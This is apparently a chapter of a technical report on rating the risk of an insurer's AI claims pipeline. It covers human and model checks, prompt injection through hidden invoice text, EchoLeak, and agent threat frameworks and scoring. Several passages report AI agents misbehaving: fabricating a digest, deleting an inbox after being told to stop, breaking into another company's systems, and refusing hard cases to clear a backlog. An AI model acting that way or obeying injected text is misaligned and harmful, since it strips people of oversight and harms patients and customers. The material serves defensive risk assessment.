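Every correctly formatted audit of degraded evidence reported the problem, but none of the 112 correctly formatted outputs from the final stage recovered from it. The warnings didn't restore the missing evidence, and the final stage may have had no way to obtain it.

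The success scores of zero are uncertain because they depend on the model's own judgements. An output counted as successful only if the model had marked it as valid, so an honest report that the evidence was inadequate may have counted as a failure. The clean baseline was also poor, which left the format figures plenty of room to rise. The experiment provides good evidence that format and substance can move in opposite directions, but little indication of how often this happens.

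A language model can also turn a technical error into a convincing story. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls such errors "fail-plausible" and describes one in a personal assistant that summarised its user's notes every night:

1. A malformed character cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned error 400, the standard code for a bad request.
2. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that carried the results.
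3. The program stored the message in its cache as if it were material from the notes.
4. Another model call, with instructions to find themes across the notes, produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important repair was a single operator that sent log messages to a separate channel.

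Wu documents 22 silent failures of an assistant over eight weeks, four of which involved fabricated content. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks raised no alarm during most of the incidents. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the incidents. The collection includes only failures that the automated checks had missed, so it can't show how well those checks work overall. It also covers only one system, and the person and the AI assistant who ran it classified the incidents themselves.

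At the insurer, the equivalent would be a pipeline that receives an error page instead of a doctor's letter, then writes a fluent refusal citing a lack of medical evidence. The refusal would look normal, so the error could continue for the longest delay that raters find credible when they estimate a batch loss. Testers should therefore inject error pages, empty documents and letters with a missing page, as well as wrong codes. The safe response is for the planner to stop and ask for the document. Any decision it makes without the document counts as a failure, even if it happens to be correct.

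### Published amplification factors

Raters may hope to use a multiplier from published research instead of running these tests. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known candidates. It compares single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks. It reports an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents, whose answers a final step combines without comparing them, and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator that checks the work.

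Kim and colleagues define these factors as a measure of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the text the agents produce. They also describe the factors as errors cascading to the final output, so it is easy to conclude wrongly that the teams failed 17.2 or 4.4 times as often as a single agent.

The ratio of failure rates is a separate measure, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks and independent teams in 37.0%, so the teams' failure rate was 1.18 times that of single agents (63.0% against 53.4%). Centrally coordinated teams succeeded in 46.3% of tasks, which gives a ratio of 1.01.

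The 17.2 figure cannot mean that a team fails 17.2 times as often as a single agent. If a single agent already fails 53.4% of the time, a team cannot fail twice as often, because that rate would exceed 100%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If n agents work on separate subtasks with independent errors, and one surviving error spoils the result, the team's failure rate is at most n times that of a single agent. A ratio of 17.2 would therefore need at least 18 agents, and Kim and colleagues tested no more than nine.

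Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a coordinator can catch some errors. Agents in independent teams overlooked previously established information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centrally coordinated teams. But the effect of central coordination on performance depended heavily on the task, raising the average score by 80.8% on financial analysis and lowering it by 50.3% on a planning game. After accounting for other features of the teams, they found that the amplification factor had no statistically significant effect on performance. An insurer that multiplied its error rate by an amplification factor of 4.4 or 17.2 would get a number with no clear meaning.

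### From a measured rate to a rating

A fault injection test can support a claim about influence. The insurer's fraud scorer, for example, was only assumed to have a "minor" influence on refusals of urgent treatment. Suppose testers take 200 genuine requests that the planner approves, raise each fraud score to 98 out of 100, and see 3 approvals turn into refusals, or 1.5% (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 4.3%). This result would support the "minor" rating for this fault, whereas 60 refusals would contradict it. NASA's influence levels don't specify percentages, so the insurer should decide what counts as minor before it sees the results.

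Raters should use the upper end of the confidence interval, particularly when a decision could kill somebody. If 1,000 genuine patients a year received falsely high scores, a rate of 4.3% would mean 43 wrongful refusals. Even if none of 200 injected errors changed a decision, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

The scorer's severity remains catastrophic whatever the results, which can change only its influence rating and, through that, its risk level.

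The result also applies only to the faults, prompts and model versions in the test. A new planner model may give the fraud score far more weight, so the insurer should repeat the injections before switching. Statistical guarantees have a similar limit. Conformal risk control, for example, can bound a system's average loss only if future cases resemble those used to set the bound. A low rate on faults the testers chose is also weak evidence about the faults an attacker would choose.

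## Deciding when a check may lower a rating

A check is a person, rule or model that can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect. Once a team has measured how often a component's errors change a final decision, it can reduce that number by adding a check. A check can lower a component's risk level, but not its severity. Teams can easily give a check too much credit, and Primatech, a process-safety firm, warns that mistakes in deciding which safeguards qualify are common.

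### Four conditions

Chemical plants use a method called layers of protection analysis, in which analysts list the safeguards between a fault and an accident and count only those that qualify. According to Process Improvement Institute (2011), a safeguard must be independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards, capable of stopping the accident, maintained, and proven to work as often as the analysts claim. For a pipeline, this comes down to four conditions:

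1. The check can see the error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information people need to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. A nurse who reads only the planner's summary can't see that the document reader got a digit wrong.
2. The check can stop the action in time. INERIS's *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), a French method for hazardous plants, adds up the time to notice a problem, diagnose it and act. A watchman who makes his rounds every two hours may need two hours just to notice a fire.
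3. The check doesn't fail for the same reason as the component. A single fault that defeats both is a common cause.
4. Somebody has tested the check in place, with its real workload. Testers can mix known errors into the ordinary cases and count how many the check stops.

Primatech adds that the same safeguard may qualify for one accident scenario and not for another. Suppose a nurse reads the hospital's original letter but sees only the five policy clauses that the retriever selected. She can catch a diagnosis that the reader misread, but she can't tell when the retriever has left out an exception to an exclusion. Her review may therefore lower the reader's risk level but not the retriever's.

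### How car makers split a requirement

ISO 26262, the automotive standard with levels from A to D, has a formal rule, called decomposition, for giving credit to a second element. *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements* explains that two components may share a level if the hazard can occur only when both fail, and if they are independent and different in kind. The levels are numbered 0 for ordinary quality management (QM), 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 4 for D. The two components' numbers must add up to at least the hazard's number. No Magic, a maker of modelling software, lists the valid splits.

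| Original level | Valid splits |
|---|---|
| D | D + QM, C + A, B + B |
| C | C + QM, B + A |
| B | B + QM, A + A |
| A | A + QM |

A component that can cause a hazard on its own keeps that hazard's full level. If a component shares responsibility for a level D hazard but can cause a level B hazard on its own, its rating can't go below B.

*Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) describes an electric motor that must not start by mistake when the car is moving fast. The control software is rated level D. The engineers add a speed sensor and software that blocks the motor above a set speed, but this addition alone does not lower the rating. They can split the requirement between the two pieces of software only if the two are independent, and programs on the same chip may not be, because they can share an operating system, firmware and memory.

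They decide there are too many of these shared parts and move the check to a small separate circuit with its own clock and power supply. The strict requirements of level D still apply, but now to this much simpler circuit, and the main processor's software needs only QM.

The burden of proof is on whoever wants the lower level. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), redundant requirements keep the original level if engineers can't assign them to sufficiently independent elements. Engineers check for independence with dependent failure analysis, which exida says examines whether a single event or cause could defeat elements that should be independent. Possible common causes for two language models include shared training data, a transcript that both misread, and an outage at a shared cloud provider.

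The insurer can adopt the requirement for independence, but the arithmetic is only an analogy, because ISO limits this part of the standard to malfunctions and excludes a system's nominal performance. A language model that misjudges a claim may be running exactly as its developers built it, with no malfunction.

### Two models that check each other

Suppose the insurer has a second language model decide every request for urgent treatment again, and stops any refusal on which the two models disagree. Each model is wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If their errors are correlated, the probability is

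P(both err) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

p is each model's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail on the same cases. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which here is the covariance divided by the variance. If each model is scored 1 when it errs and 0 when it doesn't, the covariance of the two scores is P(both err) − p², and each score has a variance of p × (1 − p).

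With ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, ten times the figure for independent models.

| Correlation | Both models wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.38 | 2.1% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 0.65 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

The values 0.38 and 0.65 come from *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tested five models on everyday calculations and compared which prompts each one got right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had the strongest correlation, at 0.65, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlations with most of the others were about 0.38 to 0.54. The formula needs this kind of correlation, although the values may be different for insurance decisions.

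If two models are both wrong but give different answers, their disagreement reveals a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they give the same wrong answer instead. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When the choice is between approving and refusing, two models that are both wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong answer, so comparing them cannot reveal the error.

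Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models. Different brand names are weak evidence that two models are independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models. They also found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks shared mistakes as correct. The insurer therefore shouldn't use one model to measure how well another one checks.

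*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites earlier research in which the correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 reflects the size and direction of errors in probabilities, so it doesn't belong in the formula. Forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

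A less accurate model can be the better check if it makes different mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that how much a model adds to a group depends partly on how independent its errors are of the other models' errors.

The insurer needs a large set of known errors from its own cases to measure what share the second model catches. A model with a 5% error rate makes only about 10 mistakes in 200 ordinary requests. If the second model caught 5 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from 24% to 76%.

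### A person who approves

A human approver is an attractive check because people may fail on different cases from a model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well approval works by having 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

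The 34 participants who were prompted about every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. The rate depended heavily on the action, with 88% approving an unnecessary call to the airport and 21% approving a public post about the user's trip. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants. These participants saw fewer prompts but did no better, approving 46% of the unrequested actions.

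A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. Participants in all three groups reported having a lot of control, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a check works.

The 40% figure can't be used as an estimate for a nurse, because the sessions took about 11 minutes, nothing real was at stake, and some of the unrequested actions were harmless. But the insurer still can't assume that a person who has to click "approve" will stop most errors.

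Other recent work suggests that a heavy workload makes approval less reliable. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reviewing an agent's information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't give a failure rate.

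*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five. This result comes from modeling a reviewer who tires, not from observing people.

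A reviewer may also go along with a machine's suggestion on the first case of the day. This is called automation bias, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites human-factors research going back to 1997 as evidence of it. A reviewer who records her own decision before seeing the planner's has less opportunity to defer to it.

None of these studies measures how a professional's catch rate falls as the number of cases rises. The most practical guidance comes from older work on chemical plants. INERIS starts a human check at confidence level 2, meaning it fails at most once in 100 times, and lowers the level for poor conditions in three tasks: getting the information, working out what to do, and doing it. Fair conditions lower the level by one and bad ones by two. A check that ends at level 2 reduces the probability of an accident by a factor of 100, one at level 1 reduces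 it by a factor of 10, and one at level 0 doesn't reduce it.

A review that doesn't fit properly into the reviewer's workload loses two points, so it earns no credit. The levels are a convention that lets analysts score a job from its working conditions. According to Process Improvement Institute, some companies are stricter and give human checks no credit at all, partly because error rates are hard to measure.

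Adding reviewers helps less than it seems. If the same person carries out two checks with the same purpose, INERIS counts them as one. When a second person repeats a verification, the credit rises by at most one level, because colleagues who trust each other may make informal arrangements.

### A fixed rule

One fixed rule at the insurer limits unreviewed payments to 5,000 euros. The payment service reads the amount from the payment order, so it checks the amount that will actually leave the account even if the document reader or the planner has made an error. Unlike a human reviewer, it also doesn't make mistakes from fatigue. But the limit doesn't check whether the payee is the right person, so it can't lower the rating for the risk of paying 3,000 euros to a stranger.

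A rule loses its independence if it relies on the output it is supposed to check. Suppose the insurer wrote software to block a refusal whenever the diagnosis code was on a list of emergencies. If the reader turned I20.0 into I20.9, the planner and the rule would both receive the wrong code, and the refusal would go through. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves a related point for self-driving vehicles in which a safety layer guards a learned one. The safety guarantee carries over if the functions meet an independence condition, which prevents a fault in one from spreading into another's output.

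Some rules also depend on a model to decide when they apply. Yan built software in which a language model reads the description of each tool and sorts it into categories such as spending or deleting, so that a user can forbid a whole category. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but unnecessary prompts rose from 4% to 7%. The insurer has few tools, so it should have people assign them to categories by hand.

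### A delay with undo

A delay holds an action for a set time so that somebody can cancel it. It works only if somebody is likely to notice the error within that time. In the batch example, a misread invoice layout costs 100,000 euros a day and the accounts department takes 20 days to notice. If the insurer held every small payment for three days, it would save the last three days' payments, or 300,000 of the 2 million euros. If monitoring found the error after one day, the hold would save everything.

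Waiting for urgent treatment harms the patient, so the insurer would have to hold the refusal and let the treatment go ahead in the meantime.

Whoever cancels the action must also be able to do so without the agent's cooperation. Yan describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to ask before acting, and that continued when she told it to stop. A mail server that kept deleted messages for 30 days would have let her restore them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone, but this is an untested design proposal. The timing rule for delays again comes from older work. INERIS requires the whole response to take significantly less time than the accident takes to develop.

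### The check has a rating too

A check gets the same severity rating as the decision it guards, so a second model that reviews refusals is rated catastrophic, like the planner. If nothing comes after that model, it also needs the most thorough level of testing.

Two components that check each other can't both get a large reduction in rating. The sum rule in ISO 26262 prevents this, because any reduction in one element's level has to be added to the other's. In the motor example, the separate circuit carried all of level D. The insurer could reasonably use a similar arrangement when the check is much simpler than the component it guards, as a payment limit is. This makes less sense when the check is another large language model, which is just as hard to test.

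A check can also do harm by stopping the wrong thing or by taking too long. Raters should therefore ask what happens when it misses an error and when it raises a false alarm. Human checks need upkeep. INERIS warns that people who never find a fault may come to see their inspections as pointless, and suggests surprise visits and sampling. Mixing known errors into the reviewer's work also counters this problem and keeps the measured catch rate current.

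### A nurse for the insurer's refusals

Suppose a nurse now reviews every refusal of urgent treatment. The insurer sets up her job to meet the four conditions, with invented numbers:

- She sees the original letter and the full policy, and can phone the hospital if a scan is blurred.
- A refusal takes effect only when she signs it. Ordinary software also sends her any request that the planner has left undecided for two hours, because the insurer counts those as refusals.
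- She records her own decision before she sees the planner's.
- In a test at her normal workload, she stops 190 of 200 known wrong refusals.

With 10 refusals a day and seven working hours, she has 42 minutes for each. On the INERIS scale, she might lose one point because she has to interpret the policy, which leaves a tenfold reduction. The test supports this, since she missed 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%, and even the upper end is below one in ten. If 5% of the planner's refusals are wrong, she misses a wrong one about every 40 working days.

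How far this should lower the planner's rating is debatable. Under the US military standard's matrix, a catastrophic function with one independent safeguard stays at index 1, the strictest, and needs redundant safeguards to reach index 2. ISO 26262 could allow a far bigger drop, to ordinary quality management, if the nurse were responsible for meeting the whole requirement. The worked example falls between the two and moves the planner's index for refusals one step, from 1 to 2. An insurer that strictly follows the military standard would keep the index at 1 until it added another independent safeguard.

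| | No nurse | 10 refusals a day | 300 refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a refusal | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Time for each review | None | 42 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Reduction on the INERIS scale | None | Tenfold | None |
| Planner's index for refusals | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Planner's overall index | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The overall index stays at 1 because the small payments still go out without review. The nurse's work lowers a whole component's rating only if the insurer splits the planner into one for refusals and one for payments. The refusals planner then gets an index of 2, while the payments planner stays at 1.

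With 300 refusals a day, the nurse has 84 seconds for each, and her test results from 10 a day no longer apply. The review doesn't fit into her working day, so it earns no credit and the index for refusals returns to 1. About 15 wrong refusals reach her every day. If she let through 40% of them, the share that Yan's participants approved, six would take effect. If she spent 42 minutes on each case instead, she would leave 290 patients without a decision. To allow just ten minutes per refusal, the insurer would need eight nurses, and it would have to repeat the test at that pace before lowering the rating again.

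## Modelling threats and scoring them

The insurer tested its nurse on wrong refusals that the pipeline had produced by accident, but an attacker who wants a wrong decision will look for an error that she is unlikely to notice. Raters therefore need a threat model that covers attackers. It should also cover the agent itself, which can do harm without an attacker if it pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted.

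### Why an attacker changes the rating

Random errors are spread over many outputs, and most of them do little damage, so their expected harm may be low. An attacker can choose the most harmful error she can cause, however rarely it would occur by chance. If she can print an invoice that causes a particular misreading, the risk score for that misreading should not be reduced because it would happen by chance on only one invoice in a million.

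Influence measured by fault injection understates the risk from an attacker, who needs only one fault that works and can keep trying. Suppose a certain kind of doctored invoice gets a payment through an insurer's pipeline in 1.5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.985ᵏ, which is 53% after 50 attempts and 95% after 200. The attacker may do better than this, because a failed attempt can show her what to change, or worse, if the insurer blocks her after the third suspicious invoice. She can also resend an invoice that has worked.

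A component's risk depends partly on the form of its output. The fraud scorer produces a number from 0 to 100. An attacker who learns which claims look honest may get a low score, but she can't pass a message through a number, so testers can cover most of her options by trying both extremes. The language guesser from the earlier example has negligible influence on refusals as long as it picks from a fixed list of languages. If it wrote free text, a sentence from the attacker could pass through it to the planner. Its influence would then be controlling for every decision the planner can make, and its colour in NASA's matrix would change from yellow to red, even if its guesses were just as accurate.

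### From trust boundaries to final decisions

Raters can build the threat model on the map they already have:

1. Mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where data passes from a source that is not trusted to a component that acts on it.
2. For each component, ask who can write its input, what it can reach, and what it can send out.
3. List the threats. Each entry names a source (an outsider, an employee or the agent itself), a route and a result.
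4. Trace each threat to a final decision and give it that decision's severity. If a harmful result matches no decision on the list, the list is incomplete.

For the insurer, step 2 gives these answers.

| Component | Who can write its input | What it can reach | What it can send out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Anyone who submits an invoice or a letter | The submitted documents | Free text and data fields |
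| Clause retriever | Staff who write the policies | The policy texts | Passages of policy |
| Fraud scorer | Anyone who submits a document, through the reader | The claim data | A number |
| Planner agent | All of the above | Customer records, the claims system, the payment service | Payments, refusals, letters |
| Letter writer | Staff who write the policies | The selected clauses | The wording of letters |

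The obvious trust boundary is where documents arrive from outside. A second lies between the reader and the planner, and developers can easily miss it because the reader is the insurer's own software. But the reader's transcript still consists of words that a stranger wrote, and processing them with a model doesn't make them more trustworthy.

An employee could also be the source of an attack. In one example published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, a disgruntled employee corrupts the database from which a public-relations agent retrieves background material. At the insurer, someone who edited a policy text could make the retriever supply a false exclusion, which could lead to a refusal of urgent treatment.

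Asking who can write a component's input should include asking who can change its software. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent programs to language models. The compromised version was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available in March 2026. In another case, the publisher of an email tool for agents released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that leaked data. An insurer that reviewed such a tool only when installing it would have found nothing wrong.

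The three questions in step 2 resemble a test by the researcher Simon Willison, who warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A single injected instruction can make an agent with all three leak data. According to Help Net Security, Meta adopted a rule based on this test that allows an agent no more than two of the three without human approval. Ristig and Hill (2026), in *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, report that researchers found all three in OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on a user's own computer and already had more than 255 published security advisories.

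The insurer's planner also has all three elements of the trifecta. But Willison's test is about data theft, and a fraudulent payment requires no private data. An agent that reads and pays invoices could pass the test and still pay an attacker, so raters should use the test to find data theft risks and should not clear an agent just because it passes.

Step 4 can reveal an outcome that the severity ratings missed. The insurer rated a wrong letter as negligible because a second letter would correct it. But if an attacker could make the planner send a letter about one customer's treatment to another person, a second letter would not make the diagnosis private again. The worked example keeps the negligible rating by assuming that ordinary software lets a letter go only to the customer it concerns, an assumption a real insurer would have to check.

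Some attacks contain no instructions. OWASP describes an attacker who takes over a minor agent in a logistics network and has it report that a full warehouse is nearly empty. A central planning agent then reroutes stock to that warehouse, causing shortages elsewhere. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would miss this attack because the false report contains only a stock figure.

### Hidden text on an invoice

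One route at the insurer looks like this, in outline:

1. A claimant submits a scanned invoice containing a line of text that a person would overlook.
2. The document reader transcribes the line along with everything else.
3. The transcript enters the planner's context, next to the insurer's instructions.
4. The planner follows the line as if it were an instruction and orders a payment of 4,900 euros.
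5. The payment service finds that the amount is below 5,000 euros and sends the money.

Step 4 is an example of prompt injection, which is possible because a language model receives its instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as a single stream of tokens. As Help Net Security explains, there is no reliable way to mark some of those tokens as commands and the rest as data.

No component failed along this route. The reader worked correctly, and a more accurate reader would be more likely to pick up faint print. The insurer's fault injection would not have found the problem either, because the testers took the wrong values they injected from the reader's past mistakes.

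The loss can also build up faster than in the accidental case. With 12 payments in one run, a single invoice might cost nearly 60,000 euros, and two would pass the 100,000-euro threshold for critical severity. It took 500 overpaid claims for the misread invoice layout to cause as much loss.

Some checks work less well against this attack than against an accident. A second language model that reads the same transcript receives the same instruction, so the transcript is a common cause of failure for both models. An employee who compares the payment with the scan may see an ordinary invoice. The 5,000-euro limit still holds, but it restricts only the size of each payment. A stronger rule would be to pay only into accounts that the customer or hospital had registered before the claim. The insurer could also restrict the reader's output to fixed fields, such as the amount and the date, which would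 block a stray sentence but not a false amount.

Fixed rules can also make attacks easier. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool, that let an attacker tamper with the environment in which the agent ran commands. Normally harmless commands could then do something else, and the tool ran them without asking the user because they were on a pre-approved list.

A 2025 flaw called EchoLeak shows that this kind of route exists in a widely used product. According to Augment Code, a software company, a prompt injection made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out internal files without any action by the user. The route began much as the insurer's would, with text from an outsider entering the context of a model that also had access to internal material, but Copilot leaked files, while the insurer's planner would send money.

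EchoLeak matters for the rating because it didn't require an employee to click anything. Raters sometimes call an attack not credible because an employee would have to do something careless first, and here nobody did. The insurer can't learn from this case how often such an attack would succeed against its own planner. To find out, it would have to get people to try to break its own pipeline.

### When the agent is the source

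Cross (2026) notes in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's production systems with no human attacker involved. The agents had found and shared a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about.

Another company's security was at stake. A map that ended at the evaluation's own tools would have shown no final decision affecting that company's security, and it might have left out the arrows along which the agents shared the exploit. Both gaps have counterparts at the insurer. Thousands of planner runs use the same model, and if they can all write to the same claim folders, they are connected even if the design treats them as separate.

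The incident is weaker evidence about likelihood. These agents found and used an unknown software flaw, and a claims planner may not have the tools to do that. A more ordinary failure for the insurer would be a planner that is told to clear its backlog and does so by refusing the requests that take longest to assess. This failure would involve no injection, and the planner would have permission for every refusal.

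Raters can cover such cases by adding the agent itself to the list of sources in step 3. For each permission, they ask how the agent could do the most harm with it while pursuing its assigned goal in a way its designers had not considered. The severity is the same as for an attack, because the patient suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it, but the remedies differ. Screening incoming documents for hidden instructions does not stop a planner from clearing its backlog by refusing requests. Requiring review before it can refuse a request helps against both this behaviour and attacks. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, reports that OWASP moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third place in its 2026 list of risks for language models.

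### What the published frameworks add

A rater who starts without a list of threats tends to name the attacks that were in the news. Four published frameworks each help in a different way to find the threats the rater would miss.

STRIDE, which engineers at Microsoft developed for conventional software, is a list of six kinds of threat. Applied to the insurer, it gives:

- **Spoofing:** an invoice appears to come from a hospital that never sent it.
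- **Tampering:** somebody alters a doctor's letter after it has arrived.
- **Repudiation:** nobody can establish which document led to a payment.
- **Information disclosure:** a customer's diagnosis reaches a stranger.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of long documents delays every other case.
- **Elevation of privilege:** a line on an invoice makes the planner do something the claimant has no right to do.

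The severity of denial of service is catastrophic, though it sounds like the mildest of these threats. The insurer counts an undecided request for urgent treatment as a refusal, so a flood of documents on a Friday evening could lead to a patient's death. A rater finds this out only by tracing the threat to a final decision.

According to Augment Code, STRIDE still works for databases and network connections but has no category for an agent's memory, through which an attack can take effect months later. IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, says STRIDE also omits poisoned training data, misaligned agents and collusion between agents. Some of these could fit into STRIDE, since poisoned data is a form of tampering, but a rater who doesn't already have them in mind is unlikely to think of them when reading the word "tampering".

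MAESTRO, from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, is a guide to where threats can arise. Ken Huang introduced it specifically for agents in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025). It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of tools and other agents. Analysts look for threats in each layer and then between layers. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, analyses a flight-booking agent, starting at the first layer with a model that has too little computing power to serve its users.

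The layers are a useful check on the map. At the evaluation layer, for example, the insurer should remember the automatic grader that selects which version of the planner it adopts. The layers depend on the version of MAESTRO. *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance released for open peer review in June, has ten layers in three domains. Adoption seems to lag behind deployment. Leath and Huang (2026) say in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that the security teams they talk to have agents in production but no threat models to match.

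OWASP's list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, which Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* dates to December 2025, is a catalogue of what goes wrong:

1. Goal hijacking
2. Misuse of tools
3. Abuse of identity and privileges
4. Supply-chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Poisoning of memory and context
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
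9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

The ten categories in OWASP's list overlap. If hidden text on an invoice tricks an agent into paying, the attack is goal hijacking because the planner adopts a false instruction, and tool misuse because the agent makes the payment. Help Net Security reports that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories. Since one flaw may appear under several categories, raters should use the list to find threats and avoid counting its entries.

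MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of attackers' tactics, techniques and case studies, which OWASP describes as based on real-world observations. It is mainly useful for arguing that an attack is credible. If a team dismisses an attack route as far-fetched, a documented case of the same technique is good evidence against that view. A technique's absence from ATLAS doesn't show that it is far-fetched, because it may just be new.

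| Framework | Question it helps with | What the rater must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | What kinds of threat apply to this component? | Threats through memory, training data and the agent's own goals |
| MAESTRO | In which parts of the system could a threat arise? | The routes and their consequences |
| OWASP top ten | What tends to go wrong with agents? | Which entries share a single cause |
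| MITRE ATLAS | Has anyone used this technique? | Threats that nobody has recorded yet |

None of the four rates a final decision at a particular company, so the severity of each finding still has to come from the insurer's own list. Agreement between them is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not all independent. Huang introduced MAESTRO and is one of the leaders of OWASP's scoring project. OWASP states that its top ten derives largely from the scoring project's risk categories and does not independently validate them.

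### How OWASP scores a flaw

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores each security flaw in an agent from 0 to 10. Ken Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion (2026) still listed it as the current version mid-year.

Scoring starts with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual method for rating flaws in ordinary software. In version 4.0, an assessor first records how hard the flaw is to exploit: where an attacker can reach it from, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on special conditions, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. The assessor then records the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, separately for the vulnerable system and for any systems beyond it. A calculator turns these answers into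 a base score. OWASP accepts only version 4.0 scores because earlier versions treat the effect on other systems differently. Assessors therefore need to check published scores, including the 9.3 that Augment Code gives for EchoLeak, before entering them in the formula.

AIVSS then adds an uplift for the agent, on the grounds that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can take actions. OWASP compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

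The size of the uplift depends on ten factors. Each scores 0 if the agent lacks the characteristic, 0.5 if the characteristic is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The last two columns show OWASP's scores for its tool-misuse example, explained below, and illustrative scores for the insurer's planner.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Tool misuse | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1 | 1 |
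| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful | 1 | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Prompts directly drive plans and tools | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | High variance, weak guardrails | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Full traceability | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
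| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 1 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools or write and run code | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | **9.0** | **5.0** |

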